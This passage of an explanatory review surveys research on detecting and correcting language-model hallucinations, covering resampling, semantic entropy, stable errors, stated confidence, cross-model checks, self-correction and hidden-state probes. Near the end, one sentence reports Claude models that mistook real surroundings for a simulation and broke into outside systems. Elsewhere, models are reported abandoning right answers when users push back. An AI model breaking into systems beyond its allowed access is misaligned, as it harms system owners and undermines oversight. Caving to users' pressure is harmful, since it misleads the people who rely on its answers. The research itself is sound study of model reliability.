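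For example, suppose a model gives the right birthday 60% of the time and a random wrong date the other 40%. If it answers twice and abstains when the dates differ, it gives the right date 36% of the time, a wrong one less than 0.1% of the time, and no answer 64% of the time. The second sample removes nearly all the errors, but also two-fifths of the right answers. More samples would recover many of these answers, because the right date would usually come up more often than any other.

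Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the penalty for errors. On a test that counts only right answers, answering twice lowers the score of the model in this example from 60 points per 100 questions to 36. If each error loses three points, answering once scores −60 and answering twice still scores about 36. When Kalai and colleagues told the four models how errors would affect their scores, answering twice did better than answering once at every penalty they tried. When an error lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero by answering once, so they would have done better by not answering any questions.

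## Errors that stay the same on every sample

Answering twice works in the birthday example because the wrong dates are random, but it would miss an error that the model repeats every time. Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the Nature study, acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's *Major research into 'hallucinating' generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

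The more often a model repeats an error, the more likely that error is to pass a check that compares samples. Suppose a program accepts an answer only if five fresh samples all repeat it. A false answer that the model gives 30% of the time passes with a probability of 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2%, while one that it gives 95% of the time passes with a probability of 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77%.

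Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because right answers drop out too. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. In a fresh sample, it has a 95% chance of repeating each of the 800 right answers and 80 of the wrong ones, and a 30% chance of repeating each of the other 120 wrong ones. After five fresh samples, the program accepts 619 right answers and 62 wrong ones, so the error rate has fallen from 20% to 9%. After 50 samples, it accepts only 62 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and the error rate is still 9%.

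### How common stable errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error stable if a model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 more samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They counted stable errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Stable errors therefore make up more of the mistakes as models get larger, so resampling catches a smaller share of them.

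The same study tested detectors on each type of error separately, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROC scores, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Errors that varied | Stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

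Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing at detecting stable errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since a stable error has an entropy of about zero, while some right answers vary a little and so look more likely to be wrong.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often users would meet these errors. It drew eight more answers to each of a set of financial questions. Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer every time on 19% of the questions, Gemma-2-9B on 14% and Llama-3.1-8B on 5%. Qwen got about 30% of the questions wrong and Llama about 40%, so these unanimous errors were nearly two-thirds of Qwen's errors but only about one in eight of Llama's. Resampling was therefore a better check on Llama, even though Llama was less accurate. On a second set of financial questions, unanimous errors occurred on between 4% and 7% of questions. The sampling software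 considered only the most likely tokens at each step, which makes answers repeat more often.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked only at wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. In five models tuned to follow instructions, these errors made up between 2.5% and 9.3% of the answers to about 22,000 factual questions. When the researchers sampled again, the models gave the same false name in 68% of these cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on models without the tuning and 0.51 on models with it. Huang and colleagues mainly blame the tuning for these confident errors. But OATML got an average of 0.79 on older models that had also been tuned this way, so the 0.51 doesn't apply to every tuned model.

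The largest of these tests of agreement, reported in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), comes from a graduate computer science course. The 53 participants drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in all. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. In 77% of the results on these questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tested it, usually two or three people using their own prompts.

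Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often than those from GPT-4.1, but were about equally accurate. The science questions had only four options, so a model could easily repeat a wrong answer. On competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, an average of 46% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, compared with 89% on the science questions. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step before answering reduced the error rate of its high-agreement answers to the science questions from 39% to 28%.

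Some errors that seem stable are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that all 37 models got wrong. The key was usually right on those questions. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same supposedly wrong option, and in six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Near-unanimous agreement on a wrong answer is therefore a good reason to check the key.

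### Where they come from

A model can learn a stable error by copying its training text accurately. If nine out of ten relevant passages repeat a popular myth and one corrects it, the model minimizes its average penalty in pretraining by giving the myth a probability of 90%. At temperature 1, ten samples would then all repeat the myth about 35% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the myth's probability rises to about 99%, and ten samples would all repeat it about 88% of the time.

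TruthfulQA is a test of 817 questions that target common misconceptions. Saadat and Nemzer report in *Certainty robustness* (2026) that the best model in the original study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models sometimes did worse because they had learned the popular falsehoods better.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. They changed the order of the worked examples for TruthfulQA and of the answer options for Med-HALT. Most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same, while far more of the medical answers changed. Some medical errors were stable too. In a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, however the options were ordered. The version without instruction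 tuning made the same mistake at first but changed its answer when the options were reordered.

Training text can also be out of date. A model trained before an election may keep naming the previous president, and nothing in its samples would show that the president had changed.

In other cases the model has the right information but the wording of the question misleads it, as also happens with people. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classic example from psychology. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah.

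Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, produced similar errors in language models in three steps:

1. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5.
2. They put the same question after a distracting introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob tries to pass a hard test with questions read out by Alice, and the text contains deliberate mistakes.
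3. When the model now answered wrongly, they measured how certain it was, using token probabilities or semantic entropy.

Between 10% and 40% of these errors had certainty scores above the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Gemma-2-27B's certainty in its errors was about the same as the 9-billion-parameter version's, or slightly higher. A filter based on variety among samples missed more errors than filters based on probabilities. All of these models had answered the plain question correctly every time, so missing knowledge did not cause the errors.

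*HACK* (2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the relevant information and how certain it is. A better question may fix an error if the model has the information, but no question can supply a fact that the model never learned. Tan and colleagues leave open how many stable errors have each cause.

### Does the model's stated confidence do better?

A model can also say how confident it is. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues compared this with resampling in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions, and each model gave a short answer with its confidence. In a separate request, they asked for the probability that the answer was true. They also drew three more answers and counted how many matched the original. They excluded a disputed question about the origin of French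 fries. Of the remaining 99, DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Probability of being true, requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement was the weakest signal for both models. All three new samples repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, including a mistake about a boxer and another about the origin of the ambulance. These stable errors account for most of DeepSeek's low score. They would have limited its AUROC to 0.78 even if every right answer had been unanimous and the five other errors had all shown some disagreement.

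Stated confidence might detect some stable errors because a model with only one candidate answer to an obscure question may still have learned that its answers to such questions are often wrong. The study does not test this explanation.

The study is also very small. With four unanimous errors out of nine, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 19% to 73%, and with two out of eight, anywhere from 7% to 59%. Three samples allow only four possible agreement scores, so more samples might have separated right answers from wrong ones better. Automatic marking also inflated the error counts at first, by counting four of DeepSeek's right answers and three of Sonnet's as wrong. In one case the answer key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, and the model had correctly said eight.

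Ding compared the same kinds of signals and got a different result. On 50 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's agreement correlated at 0.31 with being right, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability that its answer was true. The uncertainty was large enough that any of the three could be best, and the program could read the stated confidence on only 39 of the questions. Stated confidence did better on another measure, which ranks the answers by each signal and tracks the errors among those accepted first. The studies used different models, and the science questions were much harder than the trivia. Together, the studies give some reason to prefer stated confidence on easy factual questions, but not in general.

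Stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, either in equivalent words or as the probability of being wrong. The stated confidence changed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points. If a program had accepted only answers with stated confidence above 80%, the new wording would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

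The share of errors that stay the same may depend on whether the model is allowed to admit ignorance. Kim, Gal and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B many versions of each factual question. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were on questions that the model got wrong in every version without ever expressing doubt. This fell to 4% when the instructions allowed "I don't know", and on most of those questions the model now expressed doubt in at least one version. Detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of the remaining 4%.

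### Rewording the question

*SAC3* (2023) proposed having a program ask for the same fact in several wordings, as well as with different random seeds, and compare the answers. This can expose an error that depends on one wording, even if the model repeats it every time it sees that wording.

In the experiment by Kim, Gal and colleagues, at least one rewording or change of settings led the model to the right answer on 62% of the questions it had first got wrong. About ten rewordings were enough to classify most questions reliably. But on a typical question of this kind, only about 13% to 17% of 30 rewordings produced the right answer. Rewording can therefore reveal a problem, but a program that took the most common answer would usually still be wrong.

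The other 36% are errors that no rewording corrects, which Kim, Gal and colleagues call "confabulation". This group includes errors where the false answer keeps changing. For example, it would include a model that invents a new birthday every time, which ordinary resampling would catch. The 36% is therefore not a count of errors that stay the same on every sample.

Reordering the options is a simple way to reword a multiple-choice question. Ding tried two new orders on 48 science questions. GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on only 35%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. Some of their apparent certainty came from a preference for a position on the list, and drawing more samples in the original order would never have revealed this.

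The results from Simhi and colleagues suggest removing distracting material rather than replacing it. When they measured certainty by token probability, 18% to 36% of the high-certainty errors occurred with both the child's request and the test involving Alice and Bob, well above the 3% to 13% expected by chance. A program that swapped one of these introductions for the other would miss the shared errors, but asking the plain question would expose them, because the model had answered it correctly every time.

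Ganesh and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA show that misconceptions are harder to catch this way. Rewording also causes false alarms. Llama2-13B-Chat changed its answer to about 60% of the medical questions when the options changed order, though its accuracy stayed close to 35%. Some of its right answers must have changed along with the wrong ones.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not have learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made stable errors. In the example above, 62 wrong answers passed five samples. If a second model repeated 9.6% of them, about six would remain. The program would also reject right answers to any questions the second model got wrong.

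Other evidence is less favourable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

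The 9.6% and the 60% measure different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently. Tan's questions also had no fixed list of options, so more wrong answers were possible. A second model is useful mainly because it often answers correctly when the first one doesn't. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

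Ding found the same pattern in models from different companies, in a small test with 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, when about five would be expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, which could have been chance. All four models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, got the same six questions wrong.

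Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote was still wrong when most of the others shared a mistake.

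Shared errors also make marking less accurate when one model judges another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underestimated stronger models because it failed to credit some correct answers that it would not have produced.

Tan and colleagues used the second model without having it generate an answer. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, and trained a classifier on its internal state. Combining this with a classifier for the first model raised the AUROC on stable errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. In their tests, a large second model from a different family worked best. The method needs only one pass through the second model, but it requires access to that model's internal state and answers already marked right or wrong.

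### Comparing the answer with documents

A dreamer can recognise a dream because it clashes with what they know about waking life, as some of the Lincoln students did. A document can provide a similar check for a language model, because its contents don't depend on what the model has just written. If a reliable register gives a different birthday from the model's, getting the model's date in a thousand samples doesn't make it more likely to be right.

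Checking against Wikipedia beat resampling in the SelfCheckGPT experiment. Kim, Gal and colleagues found a similar advantage for outside knowledge when they tested ways to correct errors. Methods that used it corrected about 20% of the errors that no rewording had fixed, while the other methods corrected almost none.

Even so, about 80% of those errors remained. Kim, Gal and colleagues suggest that the added material helps only if it contains the missing fact. For example, a program cannot check a birthday by retrieving a biography that omits the date of birth.

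Document search is also sensitive to how a question is worded. Ganesh and colleagues gave their models a Wikipedia search program that matches words in the question with words in the articles. The models made fewer errors overall, but some errors that had been stable now varied, because rewording a question often led the program to a different document and the model's answer changed with it. Such errors are easier to detect by rewording the question, but a user who asks only once may not know that the program found the wrong document.

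A program can also misjudge what a document implies. In another part of their study, Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet 5 compare 100 claims from short biographies written by DeepSeek with the subjects' Wikipedia articles. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicting the articles. The researchers checked these by hand and overturned 15, because the article supported the claim or did not settle it. That left five contradicted claims, and another 12 could not be decided from the articles. If a program had rejected every claim Sonnet marked, three-quarters of its rejections would have been unjustified.

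The choice of document matters most for misconceptions. A search of the open web may return the same pages the model learned the falsehood from, and their agreement with the model would not be further evidence. A birth certificate is a better check on a birthday than ten websites that may have copied the date from one another.

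## When a model reviews its own answer in the same conversation

Most people who doubt a chatbot's answer ask it whether it is sure, rather than checking a record or opening a new conversation. The first answer is then part of the model's input when it produces the second, so the two are no longer independent. If they agree, it may be because of something the model learned in training, or only because the model repeated its first answer.

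### The pull of a visible answer

A language model learns to continue text, and in most text later sentences agree with earlier ones, so an answer already in the conversation is more likely to appear again. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by sometimes hiding the model's first answer. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about latitude, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. A second message asked for a final answer, with the first answer either still visible or replaced by "xx". This message also reported advice from another model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blanked out. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its answers and its stated accuracy.

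The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer and, judging from the averages, it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time. Showing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although this gave the model no new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the answers were visible.

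The NightLight volunteers also remembered their first reading, which helped them notice that the sign had changed. But when a model can see its first answer, its second tends to match, so the check has no difference to find.

The model isn't simply copying its earlier answer. In another test, researchers asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model dropped the wrong answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% for its own right answers. It still kept the wrong answer in a quarter of cases, even though it could answer such questions perfectly.

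The same model switched its answer too easily when the adviser disagreed. On a question with two options, an adviser that is right 50% of the time provides no information. Yet when the model's first answer was hidden, it usually switched to this adviser's answer unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, a model should switch only when its own confidence is below 70%, but Gemma usually switched at any confidence up to 96%.

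A user's doubts can have a similar effect. Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and replied to each answer, right or wrong, with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
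| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked whether it was sure, GPT-5.2 corrected six wrong answers and changed 72 right ones to wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten and got nine newly wrong, so its total score barely changed. If a model changes its answer after being challenged this way, that is therefore poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. These models date from 2025, and their results differ too much to predict how a newer model would respond.

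### How one error leads to another

An early mistake can also shape the rest of the same reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set was about whether a number was prime, another about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. Over 95% of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No" before working through the problem. ChatGPT was right on 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%. The design partly explains these scores, because every question in a set had the same right answer, so a model that tended to give the other answer would get nearly all of them wrong.

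After answering that 9,677 was not prime, GPT-4 gave its factors as 13 and 745, whose product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor, it correctly answered no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false explanations in this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. The model makes a second false claim because it fits the first, even though it would reject that claim if asked about it separately. The German diarist did something similar when he floated up to a ceiling in a dream and concluded that people could fly while awake.

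The models did much better when asked to think step by step before answering. They got every senator question right and made errors on at most 10% of the prime questions and 30% of the flight questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved a statement that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier errors cause later ones by changing the earlier text, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They counted a new turn as right if the model added correctly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old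 mistake did not automatically count again. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were on the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes.

Snowballing also occurs in long factual answers. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one. Claims that followed a false claim were 1.08 times as likely to be false in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model was still more accurate. After a true claim, its next claim was false about 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smallest model. The ratios imply rates of about 50% and 80% after a false claim. Part of the pattern could come from gaps in a model's knowledge, which tend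 to cluster by subject. The pattern remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers that mixed true and false claims, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

These later errors are harder to detect by resampling. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. These follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common. For instance, an invented birthplace could make an invented local school more predictable, so a detector might flag the birthplace and miss the school.

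### Answering questions without seeing the draft

A program can stop a draft from influencing its own check by removing it from view. This is the idea behind *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023), which uses one model for four steps:

1. Draft. The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. Write questions. The model reads the draft and writes questions that would test its claims.
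3. Answer them. The model answers the new questions, either with the draft in view or without it.
4. Revise. The model reads the draft again with the questions and answers, and writes a corrected version.

In one example, a chatbot included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York. When it then had to say where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her off the final list.

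The third step is like looking away from a sign in a dream when the model answers the checking questions without seeing the draft. The draft still has some influence, because the questions come from it. "Was she born in New York?" repeats the doubtful claim in the new context, whereas "Where was she born?" does not. On a set of list questions, when the model could not see the draft, 22% of the items in its final answers were right with open checking questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. When it could see the draft, 15% were right with either kind.

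Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 65B write short biographies. An automatic fact-checker then estimated what percentage of the facts were supported.

| Method | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately, without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
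| The same, plus a separate step to compare each answer with the draft | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 percentage points, less than the 7.7 points from the explicit comparison. Even a good second look is of limited use if the model then overlooks the conflict it reveals.

By a rough calculation, the full method cut the number of unsupported facts per biography from 7.3 to 3.5, while the number of supported facts fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. On lists of people with a given profession and birthplace, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but also lost about a third of the right ones.

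The draft and the check disagreed because a narrow question can bring out information that a long answer misses. Randomness did not cause the disagreement, since the model always chose its most likely token. Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, but the model answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. Chain-of-Verification can therefore catch an error that would recur every time the model wrote the same list, unless the model also repeats the error when asked about it directly.

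It is less clear whether a fresh context helps a newer model review finished work. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The score combined the share of planted errors the model found with the share of its complaints that were correct. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 out of 100, single reviews in the original session with the full history in view scored 27.1, and second reviews in that same session scored 21.7. Only the gap between 28.6 and 21.7 was statistically clear, and those reviews also differed in language. Song left out one run of the single same-session review because its records were unreliable. Including it would have made the fresh session look clearly better than the single review too. Every kind of review missed at least 70% of the planted errors.

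### Whether models correct themselves

Chain-of-Verification relies on an outside program to start every step. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could do without one if simply asked to review its work, as many researchers hoped in 2023. The test used three prompts: answer the question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1%.

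Some earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on the arithmetic rose to 97.5%. The model could correct some of its mistakes, but it couldn't identify which of its answers were wrong.

The same study compared independent answers with a debate in which copies of ChatGPT read and criticised each other's answers. On school arithmetic, a single answer was right 76.7% of the time, a majority vote of nine independent answers 88.2%, and a debate that also used nine answers 83.0%. Combining answers seems to have helped less when the copies had read each other's.

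Huang and colleagues could not say whether a model failed to correct an error because it lacked the knowledge or because it did not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by planting the same error in one of two places. In one version, the user asks "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and claims that the answer is 3. In the other, the model's own reply begins with that claim, and the model continues from there without being asked to check it. In Tsui's example, the model corrected the user, but when the error was in its own reply, it stopped without correcting it.

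Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the user made the error and in 21% when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot, *B*, is 1 − 0.21/0.60, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

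Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so these models usually had the knowledge to correct the error and needed only a prompt to use it. But the experiment added "Wait" only after errors. The GPT-5.2 results show that prompting a model to reconsider can also make it change right answers to wrong ones, so a fair test would add "Wait" after right answers too.

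Planted errors are also easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is to be expected, because a model's own mistakes are the ones its training made likely, and moving them into the user's message doesn't change what the model knows.

Other evidence suggests that the blind spot depends on how researchers plant the error. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that several open models often corrected errors introduced into their reasoning, even when they had not been trained to reason at length. A model may recover more easily partway through its reasoning than after it has stated a final answer.

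### Training a model to catch its own mistakes

Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it. In five widely used sets of examples for ordinary chat models, the typical answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other.

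To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections. Its blind spot fell by 76% on average, and from 97% to 35% on school arithmetic. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than how to do arithmetic.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model over two successive attempts at a problem. The model gets extra reward for turning a wrong first attempt into a right second one. Tsui points out that work of this kind produces self-correction without establishing what causes it.

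Reasoning models now check their work without being asked, and they do well on planted errors. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its R1 model recovered from 92% of arithmetic errors planted in its own reply and 89% of those planted in the user's message. The evidence is less encouraging for mistakes the models make naturally. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to math problems from each of eight reasoning models and examined what each model did after every possible answer it reached. Over 90% of the later checks kept a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly under 2%.

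That 2% understates how useful the checks are, since a right answer needs no correction. A better measure is the gain in accuracy from the first answer to the last, which was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If 75% of a model's first answers were right, a 3-point gain would mean a net correction of about one wrong answer in eight. Between 17% and 48% of the models' tokens came after the first answer. The models also checked more often on easy problems than on hard ones, even though hard problems need checking more.

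Kang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first, second or later possible answer, up to the sixth. Models trained on the solutions with the most checking were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on the solutions with the least. Nearly all of this gain (3.75 points) came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. This may be because almost every check in the training examples seems to have confirmed an answer that was already right. The researchers had kept only solutions that ended correctly and repeated the right answer more than six times. People who test reality only while awake get the same one-sided practice, because the right answer is always that they are awake. The experiment shows that models don't learn to correct mistakes by imitating checks that confirm right answers, but it doesn't rule out teaching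 correction in other ways.

### Telling its own words from the user's

Models treat an error differently when it comes from the user, so it matters how well they can tell who wrote what. In psychology, reality monitoring means telling what one perceived from what one imagined. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test designed for people. In half the trials, the user gave the model two words and the model copied the second. In the other half, the user gave only the first word and the model made up a partner for it. The model then had to say where the second word had come from and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. It had written the second word in both cases, so it had to judge whether the user had written it too.

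The researchers tested four versions of Gemma 3 and two Llama models. All six recognised every word they had made up when asked immediately, but they did much worse when asked after a block of 10 or 20 word pairs.

| Delayed test | Right about their own words | Right about the user's words |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| Told after each judgement whether it was correct | 56.7% | 56.5% |
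| Average | 47.6% | 66.4% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50% in every cell. Without feedback, the models tended to answer that the user had supplied the word, which raised their score on the user's words and lowered it on their own. People tend to make the same mistake in such tests, remembering imagined words as ones they saw. Feedback removed this bias, but the average score over both kinds of word stayed at about 57%. Without feedback, most of the models could hardly distinguish the two sources, though Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception.

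These results may not apply to the best current models, since all six tested are open models that are much less capable, and the exception suggests that some models can do the task. The researchers also left the software's limit on conversation length at its default, so the models may have lost access to some early turns in the longer sessions. The delayed test still resembles a common situation, in which a model refers back to a name or date from many messages earlier. If the model treats a detail it made up as one the user provided, it has less reason to check that detail.

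In the delayed test, the models' confidence was almost identical for right and wrong judgements, with an average difference of 0.001 on the six-point scale, so it would not have helped anyone spot the wrong ones. Confidence was slightly higher for right judgements than for wrong ones without feedback, and slightly lower with feedback. It varied far more between models than between right and wrong judgements.

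Models can also make the reverse error and mistake something real for something made up. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models that had been told to expect a simulation, discounted signs that their surroundings were real, and broke into outside systems.

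## Training models to report how unstable their answers are

Using an outside program to resample every answer takes several times as much computing as answering once. Researchers have therefore tried to train models to report their uncertainty in one pass, either by declining to answer or by stating how likely they are to be right. This can work only if the model's internal state already differs between answers that would change on a second sample and those that would not.

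### Signs of instability inside the model

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and recalculates this list at every layer of the network. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether hidden states contain information about semantic entropy. They took four steps:

1. The model gave its most likely answer to a question, and the researchers saved the hidden state of one token.
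2. They drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed the semantic entropy.
3. They marked the question as high-entropy or low-entropy.
4. After many questions, they trained a probe to predict this mark from the saved hidden state alone. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. It distinguished high-entropy from low-entropy questions with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It did almost as well using only the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

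The probe's estimates also changed when the model gained information. Llama-2-7B answered 26% of trivia questions correctly, and 78% when the researchers added a passage containing the answer. The average semantic entropy of its answers fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated chance of high entropy also fell, from a typical value of about 90% without the passage, although the probe's training had included no passages.

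Some of the probes' success may come from recognising the type of question, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. On biomedical questions, even probes on the early layers of Llama-2-7B predicted entropy very well. Kossen and colleagues think this is because many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which can't vary much.

The researchers also trained probes to predict directly whether an answer was right. On familiar kinds of questions, the two types of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. On a set of questions left out of training, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 2 to 11 points on average, depending on the model and answer length. Drawing ten samples still worked better than either probe.

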